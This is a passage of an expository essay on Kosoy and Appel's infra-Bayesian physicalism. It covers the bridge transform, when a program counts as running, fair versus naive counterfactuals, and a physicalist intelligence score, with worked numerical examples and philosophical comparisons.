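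The conclusion is not quite absolute, because Br(Θ) also contains contributions with missing mass. One of them puts mass ½ on output 0 with α = {0, 1} and no mass elsewhere. This may be why Kosoy says that under a single distribution "more or less" every program is running. The problem does not arise with Knightian uncertainty, because Θ also contains a contribution with mass 1 on output 1, which leaves room for any mass that s moves there.

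### What the physical state can exclude

One can often put a limit on α without working out the whole transform. For a physical state x, let sus(x) be the set of computational universes that the hypothesis allows alongside it:

sus(x) = {y ∈ Γ : (y, x) ∈ supp Θ}.

According to Proposition 2.7, if Br(Θ) puts mass on a triple (y, α, x), then α is a subset of sus(x). The proof uses the same substitution as the case of certainty. If α contained some y′ that could not occur with x, then letting s replace every computational universe with y′ would move the triple's mass to (y′, x), where no member of Θ puts mass.

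When the lamp is lit, for example, sus(x) contains the outputs 1 and 2, so α can't contain 0. When a perfectly reliable calculator shows 3,901, sus(x) contains only that product, so the program is realized. But the limit is useless when the physical states differ only in their probabilities. States a and b can each occur with either output, so sus(a) and sus(b) are both {0, 1}. Proposition 2.7 then doesn't rule out that the program never runs, although the full transform requires it to run with probability at least 0.3. Even an error rate of one in a million would make the limit useless for the calculator.

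Kosoy and Appel also checked that the transform does not distort the beliefs it starts from. By Proposition 2.1, forgetting α in every member of Br(Θ) gives back exactly Θ:

pr_{Γ×Φ} Br(Θ) = Θ.

The transform therefore preserves the agent's beliefs about physics and the outputs of programs, and only adds beliefs about which facts are manifest. Half of the proof is immediate, because when s leaves every computational universe unchanged, the substitution condition requires that forgetting α gives a member of Θ.

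For the other half, *infra bayesian physicalism proofs part i* shows that every member of Θ comes from some member of Br(Θ). The proof starts with any member of Θ and attaches the set α = {y} to each pair (y, x). A substitution then either leaves y unchanged or moves it out of {y}, in which case the deletion removes the mass. The result is never larger than the original member, so it belongs to Θ because ultracontributions are downward closed. Without the smaller contributions, the test would reject even these harmless cases.

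### Why any program might be running

Attaching α = {y} to every pair means supposing that the world runs every program under consideration. This supposition always passes the test, so the transform can show that a program must be running, but never that it isn't. With the stuck display, both {3,901} and {3,901, 3,911} pass, so the program may be unrealized or may be running somewhere.

The highest probabilities of *realized* and *unrealized* therefore need not add up to 1. In the example with states a and b, they are 1 and 0.7 respectively. For the stuck display, both are 1. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies the framework to an agent observing a quantum system. The highest probability that the world contains a copy of the agent with a given history is always 1, so it can't be used to compare histories. The paper instead studies the highest probability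 that no such copy exists.

Proposition 2.4 is the general result. Suppose θ belongs to Br(Θ), and η comes from θ by moving some mass from triples (y, α, x) to triples (y, α′, x), where α′ is a subset of α that still contains y. Then η also belongs to Br(Θ). Shrinking the set of manifest facts can only increase deletion, so for every s, η leaves no more mass on any pair than θ does. This is enough because Θ contains everything smaller than its members.

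Kosoy and Appel state the proposition in terms of expected values, writing η ⪯ θ if no nonnegative function that stays the same or rises as α grows has a higher expected value under η than under θ. Kosoy used the max-flow min-cut theorem to prove that this condition is equivalent to the one about moving mass. By this theorem, the greatest possible flow through a network equals the capacity of its narrowest bottleneck. In the network, the mass of η enters at each triple, passes to triples with the same y and x and an equal or larger α, and leaves each triple in an amount no greater than θ's mass there. The condition on expected values ensures that no bottleneck is too narrow for all of η's mass to get through. The resulting flow shows which mass to move where.

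Kosoy and Appel defend the one-sidedness by arguing that a closer look at the world might reveal small features that depend on further programs. For example, a hypothesis that describes only the stuck calculator's display gives no sign of the multiplication, but a description of the circuits might show that the chip works and has computed the product. They wanted added physical detail to narrow an agent's beliefs about α and never overturn them, so they couldn't let a coarse description establish that a program is not running.

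This seems right for coarse descriptions, but it is less convincing for a hypothesis that claims to describe every physical detail, because a closer look could then reveal nothing more. The one-sidedness also has the drawback of restricting what such an agent can want, and the conservative bridge transform of 2025 is not one-sided.

### Grounds for choosing this definition

The usual explanation of Definition 1.1 is that y can vary freely within α, but this idea was not the original motivation. Kosoy and Appel justify the definition mostly by its mathematical properties, which include those above and others that concern more detailed hypotheses and mixtures of hypotheses.

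*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes the framework as still somewhat tentative, and remarks that allowing every function s "doesn't feel fully principled". Each element of Γ, or computational universe, assigns outputs to programs, but s can ignore this structure. It might change every program's output in one computational universe and treat another in an unrelated way. With three programs that output 0 or 1, Γ has 8 elements, and there are 8^8, or nearly 17 million, such functions. The paper's results depend mainly on the ability to replace any computational universe with any other, so they might still hold for a narrower choice of functions.

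Propositions 2.1, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.7 would still hold if the bridge transform used only the function that leaves every computational universe unchanged and the functions that replace all of them with the same one, because their proofs need no others. But this restricted transform would not always agree with Kosoy and Appel's. Suppose the physical state is the result of a fair coin toss, with 0 for heads and 1 for tails. A hypothesis allows a program's output to be always 0, always 1, or always the same as the coin, along with all mixtures of these, but not always the opposite of the coin.

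In one contribution, the output matches the coin and α is always {0, 1}. Replacing both outputs with 0, or both with 1, gives a result the hypothesis allows, so the restricted transform would accept the contribution. The full transform rejects it because s can also swap 0 and 1, which would make the output always the opposite of the coin. If one can change y at will within α, this swap should be permitted, so the restricted transform is too narrow. But the swap affects only one program, so it does not justify functions that scramble the outputs of many programs together.

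A set of axioms could settle which functions to allow, if it listed the properties a bridge transform ought to have and only one operation provably had them all. No such set is yet known. Propositions 2.1, 2.4 and 2.7 are not enough, because they also hold for an operation that always attaches α = {y} and so counts every program as running in every world. Proposition 2.6 rules that operation out, but it covers only a single program with two possible outputs. The restricted transform satisfies all four propositions and still gives a different answer about the coin. Kosoy and Appel's other results may exclude the restricted transform, but nobody has shown that they leave only one candidate.

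## How the answer depends on the hypothesis

Two people may describe the same calculator differently, for example because one knows more about it or examines its circuits as well as its display. Their conclusions about which programs it runs should then differ only in orderly ways. Kosoy and Appel proved several propositions to show that the bridge transform, Br, behaves well in this respect.

### Applying the transform twice

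The manifest facts α should contain everything that the physical state reveals about programs. If they do, one can discard the physical state, put α in its place, and lose nothing. Proposition 2.8 confirms this. Let Λ be the belief over pairs (y, α) that remains after one forgets the physical states in Br(Θ). One can then treat α as a physical state and apply the transform again:

Br(Λ) = [(id_Γ × diag)_* Λ]↓.

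Here diag copies α, turning each pair (y, α) into (y, α, α). The arrow adds every contribution that results from shrinking the new copy but not the old one. The new set of manifest facts can therefore always equal the old one but is never larger. Dropping the old copy gives back Λ.

The earlier program with a faint physical trace illustrates this. The probability that it is unrealized could be at most 0.7. When α serves as the physical state, output 0 can be paired with {0, 1} with probability 0.7 and with {0} otherwise, while output 1 can be paired with {0, 1} with the same probability and with {1} otherwise. These two distributions overlap by 0.7, so the second application gives the same answer as the first. Kosoy's suggestion that the framework could do without physical states relies on this property.

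### Narrower beliefs and finer descriptions

An agent narrows its belief by ruling out some of the contributions in it. According to Proposition 2.9, if Θ₁ ⊆ Θ₂, then Br(Θ₁) ⊆ Br(Θ₂), so narrowing a belief never adds a possibility about what is running. This holds because a contribution belongs to Br(Θ₁) only if every substitution turns it into a member of Θ₁, and every member of Θ₁ is also in Θ₂.

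Suppose an agent doesn't know whether its calculator works or is stuck at 3,901. A display of 3,901 is then compatible with either candidate value of 47 × 83, so the multiplication may not be running. If the agent rules out the fault, each display is compatible with only one value, so the multiplication is certainly running.

The conservative bridge transform, the later version that counts a program as running only where the hypothesis gives a reason why it must, lacks this property. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives a counterexample with one physical state and a program that outputs 1 or 2. If the agent leaves the output completely open, the transform implies that the program is not running. If the agent becomes certain that the output is 1, the program counts as running, which the wider belief had ruled out. Kosoy and Appel's original transform avoids this reversal only because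 it never rules out that a program is running.

A finer physical description also narrows the answer. Let Φ₂ be a set of detailed states, Φ₁ a set of coarse ones, and t the function that gives the coarse state for each detailed one. Proposition 2.10 compares two procedures. One can apply the transform to the detailed hypothesis and then forget the detail, or forget the detail first and then apply the transform. Every possibility that the first procedure leaves open is also open under the second:

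(id × t)_* Br(Θ) ⊆ Br((id × t)_* Θ).

In the example with the faint trace, output 0 led to states a and b with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and output 1 led to them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose we look more closely and find that state a comes in two shades, light when the output is 0 and dark when it is 1. The two distributions now overlap only in state b, by 0.3, so the program must run with a probability of at least 0.7. Under the coarser description, the minimum was only 0.3.

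But extra detail doesn't always reveal anything about programs. Suppose instead that the shade is light or dark with equal probability, whatever the output. Output 0 then gives light, dark and b probabilities of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3, and output 1 gives them 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The overlap is still 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7.

Proposition 2.11 generalizes this case. If the detailed state depends on the outputs of programs only through the coarse state, adding the detail does not change the belief over pairs (y, α). For example, a coin toss could determine the shade without using the output of any further program. The result also holds if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the shade, because nothing in the hypothesis then requires the shade to depend on the output.

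If a coarse description implies that a program must run, then, no consistent refinement can overturn that conclusion.

### Mixing two hypotheses

Mixing hypotheses is more dangerous because it can erase a record that each of them contains. This happened in the earlier case, which pooled a working calculator with one that always shows the wrong candidate. Kosoy and Appel's example has the same structure. A program outputs 0 or 1, and the physical state is also 0 or 1. The state copies the output under one hypothesis and inverts it under the other, and the program certainly runs under either one.

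| Output | State if it copies | State if it inverts | State under the even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 or 1, with probability ½ each |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 or 1, with probability ½ each |

The mixture ½Θ₁ + ½Θ₂ consists of every contribution formed by averaging a member of Θ₁ with a member of Θ₂. One such contribution puts ½ on each state with output 0, and another puts ½ on each state with output 1. A candidate distribution for the transform puts all its mass on output 0 and α = {0, 1}, half of it with each state. Keeping output 0 in the substitution gives the first contribution, and replacing 0 with 1 gives the second. Both belong to the mixture, so the transform includes the candidate, and the program may be unrealized with probability 1.

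The highest probability that the program is unrealized is lower when the weights are uneven. If the copying hypothesis has weight p, this probability is twice the smaller of p and 1 − p. With p = 0.9 it is 0.2, the same as for the earlier calculator that errs one time in ten.

Proposition 2.12 guarantees that mixing can lose information about what is running but never create it:

pBr(Θ₁) + (1 − p)Br(Θ₂) ⊆ Br(pΘ₁ + (1 − p)Θ₂).

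Labeling each state with its hypothesis fixes this, as before, and gives the four states copy-0, copy-1, invert-0 and invert-1. Copy-0 can occur only with output 0, and invert-0 only with output 1. A contribution that puts mass on α = {0, 1} with state copy-0 now fails, because replacing output 0 with 1 gives a pair that neither hypothesis allows. Every state now identifies the output, so the program certainly runs. By Proposition 2.13, the two sides of the formula above are equal whenever the state spaces are disjoint.

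The example works like a one-time pad, a cipher that combines each message with a random key. Someone with the key can recover the whole message, but the encrypted text alone reveals nothing about it. Here the state is the encrypted output, and the label "copy" or "invert" is the key. The transform's answer depends on how an agent divides up its uncertainty. An agent that is unsure which of two laws holds has two hypotheses, and the program runs under both. Another agent may have a single hypothesis, in which chance selects copying or inverting and leaves no record of the choice. That agent need not conclude that the program runs, even though both agents may assign the same probabilities to every combination of output and unlabelled state.

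That seems defensible if the second agent believes nothing in the universe records the choice. Each element of Φ covers all of space and time, so if a coin toss determined the choice, a complete description would include the toss, even if nobody could recover its result.

### Small changes and infinite sets

When all the sets are finite, the transform is continuous (Proposition 2.17), so a small enough change in a hypothesis changes the answer only slightly. For instance, if a calculator shows the wrong candidate with probability ε ≤ ½, its multiplication may be unrealized with probability at most 2ε. At an error rate of one in a million, which made the limit from Proposition 2.7 useless, that probability is at most two in a million.

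Continuity fails when there are infinitely many physical states. Suppose a needle can point anywhere between 0 and 1. It points to ½ if a program outputs 0, and to ½ + 1/n if the program outputs 1. For every n, the two positions differ, so the program certainly runs. In the limit, the positions coincide, and the program may be unrealized with probability 1.

The jump comes from treating the needle's position as exact. If random vibration spread each position evenly over a millimetre, and the output shifted the needle by a thousandth of a millimetre, the program would only have to run with probability 0.001. That probability would fall smoothly to 0 as the shift disappeared. Kosoy and Appel also expect a weaker property, Scott continuity, to still hold in the infinite case. Roughly, if a series of beliefs narrows towards a limit, their transforms narrow towards the transform of that limit.

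Infinitely many programs raise another difficulty, because Γ is then infinite and one has to decide which substitutions s from Γ to Γ to allow. Kosoy first considered letting Γ be any compact Polish space (a standard class of well-behaved infinite spaces), with the transform depending only on which computational universes are close to which. That ran into problems, and in notes from a January 2023 workshop Kosoy proposed a new structure, the *profinite field space*.

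A profinite field space consists of a set of indices and a finite set of values for each index. For Γ, the indices are programs and the values are their possible outputs. A function between two such spaces is admissible if

- each new value depends on only finitely many old values, and
- each old value affects only finitely many new values.

Replacing every computational universe with one fixed universe is admissible, because no new output then depends on any old one. Giving every program the output that one particular program had before is not admissible, because a single old output then affects infinitely many new ones. Yet that function is continuous in the usual sense, so the second condition adds something that continuity does not provide. (The name refers to Markov random fields, which are probability distributions in which each variable interacts directly with only some of the others.)

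The definition of profinite field spaces partly answers the complaint that substitutions ignore how a computational universe is divided into separate programs. But when there are finitely many programs, every function is still admissible, so the definition gives no reason to exclude substitutions that scramble many outputs at once.

### Whether manifest facts are objective

Suppose one agent has worked out that 47 × 83 = 3,901 and another has not, and both consider a world whose only calculator is stuck at 3,901. They agree about every physical detail. The multiplication counts as realized under the first agent's hypothesis, which contains only the correct product, but may be unrealized under the second agent's, which leaves the product open. More generally, Proposition 2.7 implies that any mathematical fact a hypothesis includes as certain is manifest in every state the hypothesis allows.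 Which programs the world runs therefore seems to depend on which agent's hypothesis we use.

Kosoy and Appel raise this objection themselves. They reply that the agent is part of the universe, so once it learns a fact, its memory is a physical record of that fact. The first agent was wrong to think that the stuck calculator was the only relevant object, because the agent's own brain or computer also contains the product. They add that a second agent who knows the first is a rational physicalist must agree that the facts in any hypothesis the first learns are manifest. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* turns the same idea into a requirement on beliefs, so an agent can't be confident that 7 × 9 = 63 unless something somewhere computes it.

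This reply works well for facts that an agent has calculated, because its memory would differ if the product did. It is less convincing for a fact that a designer wrote into the agent's prior. If the designer guessed 3,901 and happened to be right, the agent's memory, like the stuck display, would be the same whatever the product was. The transform would still count the program as realized, because it takes account only of what the hypothesis leaves open. The reply therefore seems to need a prior that leaves open every result the agent has not yet computed.

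A world might also not contain the agent, in which case the agent's memory could not record anything there. Kosoy told Filan that an agent can more or less ignore such worlds. Ignoring them protects the agent's decisions, but it doesn't settle which computations those worlds run.

A stronger defence would be a theorem that physicalist agents must agree. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two Bayesians have the same prior and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities are equal. Kosoy pointed out to Filan that Cartesian agents do not really share a prior, because each defines its hypotheses in terms of its own observations. Kosoy conjectured that physicalist agents in the same universe would satisfy a theorem like Aumann's. Such a theorem would rule out disagreements like the earlier one between an AI and its makers about whether the world is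 a simulation.

Kosoy and Appel think agreement matters for alignment, since a user and an AI that disagreed about which programs are running could share a loss function and still pursue different goals. They list the theorem among the problems they do not clearly know how to approach. The prior is again an obstacle, because two agents whose hypotheses are all about programs and their outputs could still start with different weights on those hypotheses.

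### Why a rock does not run every program

Philosophers have long asked why a calculator computes and a rock does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* traces one early answer, the *simple mapping account*, to Hilary Putnam. On this account, a physical system performs a computation if its states can be matched with the computation's states so that each physical change mirrors a computational one. But if the morning sun warms a rock one degree at a time, and we label the successive temperatures 0, 1, 0 and 1, the rock qualifies as a device that repeatedly flips a bit.

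In 1988 Putnam used this kind of relabelling to argue that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton (a machine with finitely many states) without inputs or outputs. Hemmo and Shenker (2022), in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, illustrate the argument with a system that passes through eight states between 12:00 and 12:07. Labelling the states alternately 1 and 0 gives the sequence 10101010, while labelling the first four 1 and the last four 0 gives 11110000, although the system has done the same thing. There are 2^8 = 256 such labellings, one for each possible sequence of eight bits. If such a labelling is all it takes to compute, calling something a computer tells us almost nothing about it.

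David Chalmers and Jack Copeland replied that a real implementation must also follow the computation's rules in situations that did not occur. A rock at the same temperature in the evening would cool instead of warming, so it does not follow the rule for reversing a bit. Copeland also objected that Putnam picks the computation first and then invents labels to fit.

Kosoy and Appel's test is also counterfactual. Chalmers and Copeland hold mathematics fixed and ask what the system would do under other physical conditions, whereas Kosoy and Appel use the bridge transform to ask whether the physical world would look different if the program had a different output. The sun would warm the rock in the same way whether 47 × 83 were 3,901 or 3,911, so a hypothesis that describes the rock this way gives no reason to think that the rock runs the multiplication. Someone could label the noon temperature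 "3,901", but if the product were 3,911, only their choice of label would change.

This blocks the inference from labels to computation, but it doesn't show that the rock isn't running the program, because the original transform never shows that a program isn't running. The definition also allows a hypothesis under which the rock does run the multiplication, because its temperature would have been different if the product had been different.

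Evidence can refute such a hypothesis if it predicts temperatures from products that nobody has yet worked out, but not if someone tailors it to a finished record. A simplicity prior could penalize the tailoring, since an arbitrary table of labels for n steps takes about n bits to write down, which lowers the hypothesis's weight by a factor of about 2^n. That factor is only 256 for eight steps, but 2^1000 for a thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar 2019 proposal by Millhouse, which favours mappings that a short program can compute. Kosoy and Appel's answer to Putnam therefore relies on a prior that their 2021 paper did not define.

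The opposite mistake is harder to exclude. Suppose a hypothesis calculates the motion of every particle without using the outputs of programs in Γ. It correctly predicts that the calculator will show 3,901, but it leaves the product open, as though the display would be the same whatever the product was. In effect, every calculator is stuck under this hypothesis. Another hypothesis could make the same predictions while making the display depend on the product, and no observation would distinguish the two. If nothing under the first hypothesis depends on the agent's actions, the agent can ignore that hypothesis when choosing them. Calculating so much physics without relying on other programs may also be infeasible. But neither consideration establishes which hypothesis is right about the calculator.

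The framework is also more permissive than many philosophical accounts. A calculator that always shows the wrong candidate still counts as running the multiplication, because its display depends on the product. The *mechanistic account*, on which a computer is a mechanism with the function of processing its inputs according to a rule, would count this as a malfunction. The framework also does not distinguish a fast method of multiplication from a slow one if the agent is certain that they give the same result. It identifies which results are physically manifest, but not how the world produced them.

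Hemmo and Shenker argue that no restriction on labels removes the whole problem, because even under stricter definitions, fairly simple systems perform more than one computation at once. Anyone who thinks that the mind is a computation must therefore say which of the brain's many computations it is. Hemmo and Shenker conclude that physics can single one out only if kinds of mental state are identical with kinds of physical state. Kosoy and Appel can say which programs the world runs without singling one out, because α can make the outputs of many programs manifest together. Identifying which of those programs is a particular person would still require another criterion.

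### Structural realism and an unpersuaded reader

Kosoy considers *ontic structural realism* and Luciano Floridi's informational realism the closest existing views in philosophy. Structural realists hold that science discovers how things are related rather than what they are in themselves. Epistemic structural realists think structure is all that people can know about the world, while ontic structural realists think it is all that fundamentally exists. In *A defence of informational structural realism* (2008), Floridi argues that the two positions are compatible and defends a version of structural realism based on information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites his paper in connection with computational structuralism, the view that the universe is nothing more than a computational structure.

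Kosoy's view clearly resembles structural realism, since a physicalist agent ultimately cares about pairs (y, α) and drops the physical states. The framework may also help with what Hamlin (2025), in *The universal theory of structure*, calls the "collapse problem" for structural realists: if the world is only structure, what distinguishes physical structure from mathematical structure? In Kosoy and Appel's terms, the correct y is the same in every world, because 7 × 9 is 63 everywhere, while α, the facts that are physically manifest, differs between worlds. This distinguishes the two kinds of structure formally, but it doesn't explain what makes a fact manifest once the physical states are dropped. Critics of purely computational worlds also object that nobody has explained how such worlds could give rise to physical qualities and causes.

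Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that the formalism settles such questions. In a forum exchange with Kosoy, Soares called it a plausible guess but could not see how to reach it from ordinary intuitions about when a physical process reflects a logical procedure. Soares accepted that the mathematics could give consistent answers to questions such as whether a person who drinks alcohol starts to run a different algorithm, but wanted an explanation that would clear up the original confusion. Soares thought that taking the theory seriously would require believing that the universe contains an assignment of outputs to programs in addition to its physical state.

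Kosoy replied that such an explanation would be useful but hard to separate from the messy details of human psychology. Kosoy prefers to ask whether a claim leads to an elegant mathematical theory that meets reasonable requirements and fits well with other theories.

Soares's worry about an extra ingredient in the universe seems answerable. For programs that halt, y can represent mathematical facts the agent is uncertain about, which need no physical location. The joint belief is harder to defend, because it includes claims about how a calculator's display would look if 47 × 83 were 3,911, which is impossible. Kosoy and Appel show what follows once an agent believes these claims, but they do not explain what would make one true and another false.

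## How the agent finds itself and compares policies

Kosoy and Appel write G for the agent's source code, a program that takes a history h and outputs an action. If the world runs G on h, then somewhere in it the agent has had the experiences recorded in h and is deciding what to do next. Under a given hypothesis, the agent's possible experiences are therefore the histories on which the world runs G. The bridge transform identifies these runs of G the same way it identifies any other running program.

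### Searching the world for one's own code

To explain the search, Kosoy gave Filan the example of an agent that wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent can respond to the room by raising its left or right hand. It compares what the physical world would be like if G output "left" on "red" with what it would be like if G output "right". If the two would differ, something physical depends on that output, so the world runs G on "red" and the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. The test doesn't refer to cameras or pixels.

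The test also ignores how many identical copies of the agent there are. A world may run G on both "red" and "green", and in that sense contain two copies with different experiences. But if ten machines all run G on "red", the manifest facts α are the same as if only one did. Some philosophers would say that you are ten times as likely to find yourself in the world with ten copies. Kosoy thinks the number of identical copies is not even well defined. Two servers in different rooms may seem to be two copies, and perhaps they still are when side by side, but it is unclear how many copies there are on a single computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays.

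To search for G, the agent has to know G. A program can't simply contain its own full text as data, because the text would then have to contain itself, and so on without end. Programmers avoid this by *quining*, named after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The following instruction shows the trick:

Write out the next phrase, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write out the next phrase, then write it again in quotation marks:"

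Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the whole instruction. A program can build its own text in the same way and pass it to the rest of its code instead of printing it.

People arguably don't know their own source code, but Kosoy does not consider this a problem. Someone who wants advice from the theory can follow a procedure that obtains its own code by quining, in effect running a physicalist agent inside themselves with their own prior and preferences. Someone who only wants to assess an agent needs to know its code, but the agent itself doesn't need to know it. One drawback of using the procedure for advice seems to be that the person's memories from before they adopted it would have to enter through the prior, because the procedure looks for places where the world runs it. Kosoy also notes that quining can have more than one solution, in which case the theory may recommend more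 than one course of action.

### Supposing that the agent follows a policy

To compare policies, the agent has to work out what would happen if it followed each one. Its action after a history h is the output of G on h, and every computational universe y specifies that output. Let G^y(h) be the action that y specifies.

The obvious way to suppose that the agent follows a policy π is to require G to agree with π everywhere. Kosoy and Appel call this the naive counterfactual. By their Definition 1.4, it allows the pairs

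C^π_naive = {(y, α) ∈ elΓ : G^y(h) = π(h) for every history h}.

This follows *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent adopts the policy that looked best before it had observed anything, and assumes that every copy of its code will follow that policy. Such counterfactuals are also useful in Newcomb-like problems, where something in the environment predicts the agent's choice. But the naive counterfactual makes the agent take into account copies of itself with false memories, so it can't trust its own memory and therefore can't learn.

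An invented case shows how this goes wrong. Suppose an agent can run a test to find out which of two equally likely worlds it is in. In world 1, the test is positive. The agent repeats it, gets the same result, and then must pull either the left lever, for a loss of 0, or the right lever, for a loss of 0.4. In world 2, the test is negative, but a machine runs G on a false memory of two positive tests. If this copy chooses the left lever, the machine inflicts a loss of 1 on the real agent. If it chooses the right lever, nothing happens.

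Under the naive counterfactual, the policy's choice after two positive tests also applies to the copy. The expected loss is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 for choosing left and ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0 = 0.2 for choosing right. So the agent chooses right, although the tests were meant to show that left is better. More tests would not help, because the machine could invent a longer memory.

### Real memories and working computers

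Kosoy and Appel's fair counterfactual, Definition 1.5, requires G to agree with π only on certain histories. For a pair (y, α), they let H_yα be the set of histories h that meet two conditions:

- wherever h records that the agent took action a after an earlier history g, every computational universe in α has G output a on g;
- some destiny that begins with h is consistent with y in what it says about the agent's computer.

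The counterfactual then allows the pairs

C^π_fair = {(y, α) ∈ elΓ : G^y(h) = π(h) for every h in H_yα}.

The first condition requires that the world ran G at every earlier step of h and that G chose the actions recorded in h. It does not require the world to run G on h itself. A copy that starts with an invented past fails this condition, as does a copy that remembers doing something the agent would not have done.

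In the two-lever case, the machine in world 2 ran G on a memory of two positive tests but never on a memory of just one. The false memory therefore has a gap, and π doesn't apply to it. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about what the copy will do, so it assumes a loss of 1 in world 2 whatever its policy. The expected loss is now ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 for choosing left and ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 1 = 0.7 for choosing right. The agent therefore chooses left, which the tests support.

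Filan asked whether sleep or a general anaesthetic would create such a gap. Kosoy said that neither would, because a history is only a sequence of actions and observations. The sequence is continuous if it resumes where it left off, however much time has passed.

The second condition concerns a computer that Kosoy and Appel assume the agent can use to run other programs. A history in which the computer reports that 47 × 83 = 3,911 is inconsistent with any y in which the product is 3,901, so the agent is not answerable for what it does after the false report. Without this condition, the agent could not rely on anything it calculated, for the same reason that the naive agent could not rely on the tests.

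The fair counterfactual can lead the agent to choose a policy with a higher true loss. If world 2 is as described, the machine really will respond to whatever G outputs on the false memory. Choosing left after two positive tests then has a true average loss of 0.5 over the two worlds, compared with 0.2 for choosing right. The agent gives up some influence that it really has so that it can act on what it learns. Kosoy and Appel accept this because no guarantee about learning is possible otherwise, and *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* likewise lists an uncorrupted memory among the assumptions that formal guarantees need.

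Kosoy and Appel call the definition tentative. The only result they cite in its favour is that C^π_fair does not depend on what π recommends in impossible situations. Suppose h is a history in which the agent took action a after g, although π recommends something else after g. If h were in H_yα, G would have to output a on g. But the shorter history g would then be in H_yα too, so G would also have to output what π recommends there. No allowed pair (y, α) can satisfy both, so what π recommends after h makes no difference.

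As another check, Kosoy (2021) proves in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* that, under certain conditions, when the agent has a separate environment, every policy has the same loss under the fair counterfactual as in the Cartesian model. One step of the proof shows that if the agent's actual destiny is d, its experiences are exactly the histories that make up d. If a history departs from d at an observation, policies that fit d can respond to it differently, so nothing requires the world to run G there. If it departs at an action, it contains an action that no policy fitting d would take. However, this agreement does not show that the definition is right for agents without a separate environment. Kosoy and Appel hope that theorems about learning will show whether it is.

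### The loss of a policy

The agent can now calculate the loss of a policy π from its prior ζ and its hypotheses Θᵢ. As before, it transforms each hypothesis separately, drops the physical states and averages the results, which gives a single belief over pairs (y, α):

Λ = Σζ(i) pr_elΓ Br(Θᵢ).

Next, it supposes that it follows π, by keeping only the contributions in Λ that have no mass outside C^π_fair. If ⊤_C stands for the set of all contributions with no mass outside a set C, what remains is the intersection of Λ with ⊤_C for C = C^π_fair. Finally, it takes the worst-case expected value of its loss function L over the remaining contributions:

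L_pol(π, ζ) = (Λ ∩ ⊤_C)(L), with C = C^π_fair.

The agent prefers the policy for which this number is smallest.

If an average of contributions has no mass outside C, then neither does any contribution with positive weight. One can therefore impose the policy on each hypothesis separately, find the worst case under each, and average the results. This makes small examples easy to work out by hand.

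### A red room and a green room

Suppose the agent considers two worlds equally likely. One has a red room and runs G on "red", and the other has a green room and runs G on "green". The agent responds to either colour by raising its left or right hand. The rooms are from Kosoy, but the losses here are only illustrative. In the red room, the loss is 0.2 for raising the left hand and 0.6 for the right. In the green room, it is 0.9 for the left hand and 0.1 for the right.

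In the first world, the physical state depends on G's output on "red" but not on its output on "green". The set α can therefore contain computational universes that disagree about the output on "green", and the response to "green" has no effect on the loss. In the second world, the response to "red" has no effect. (The original transform can't rule out that each world also runs G on the other colour. But this would not be the worst case under the loss functions that Kosoy and Appel use, so it does not change the result.)

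| Response to red | Response to green | Loss in first world | Loss in second world | Loss of policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| left | right | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| right | left | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| right | right | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 |

Changing the response to red from right to left lowers the policy's loss by 0.2, whatever the response to green. The best policy is to raise the left hand in the red room and the right hand in the green room. An ordinary Bayesian agent that saw a red room would conclude that it was in the first world and raise its left hand. The physicalist agent also raises its left hand, but without changing the weights of ½, because its response to red affects the loss only in the first world.

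Choosing a policy in advance also gives weaker evidence the right weight. Suppose instead that the agent sees a red room with probability 0.8 in the first world and 0.2 in the second. Its response to red now matters in both worlds, with a weight of ½ × 0.8 = 0.4 in the first and ½ × 0.2 = 0.1 in the second. The ratio is 4 to 1, the same as Bayes' rule would give after the agent saw red.

### Measuring the intelligence of a program

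The policy loss treats the agent's code and its policy as if they could vary independently, but the code determines the policy. Kosoy and Appel therefore also define a score for the code. Let G* be the policy that G actually implements, and let ξ be a probability distribution over policies to serve as a baseline. By Definition 1.6, the *physicalist intelligence* of G is

g(G | ξ; ζ, L) = −log Pr[L_pol(G, π, ζ) ≤ L_pol(G, G*, ζ)], with π drawn from ξ.

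The probability is the chance that a policy drawn at random from the baseline does at least as well as G's own policy. If it is 1 in 1,024, the score is 10 bits, using logarithms to base 2. Each additional bit halves the probability. If the baseline gives the four policies in the two-room example equal probability, a program that implements the best policy scores 2 bits, because only one policy in four does as well. A program that always raises its left hand scores about 0.4 bits, because three of the four policies do at least as well.

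The score depends on the prior ζ and the loss function L, so it measures how good the policy looks given those beliefs and aims, not how well the program will do in the actual world. Because the code G appears on both sides of the inequality, the formula compares the agent's policy with what would happen if the same program behaved differently. Two programs with the same policy can therefore get different scores if one runs in the world and the other doesn't.

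AIXI is the best possible agent by its own standard, but it has no physicalist counterpart with an infinite score. In the example, no program can score more than 2 bits, because the best policy is one of the four in the baseline. An uncomputable agent such as AIXI has no score, since it has no source code for the world to run. Extending the definition to agents with infinitely long code might not produce an ideal agent, because that agent would have to implement the best policy for an agent with its own code. Changing the code to implement a better policy may change which policy is best, and it isn't obvious that this process ends.

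Kosoy and Appel expect that with an infinite time horizon there are agents with arbitrarily high finite scores. Such an agent could obtain its own code by quining, then search through policies until it found one whose loss was within some small ε of the minimum. They list the proof as an open problem.

### Answers to the four Cartesian failures

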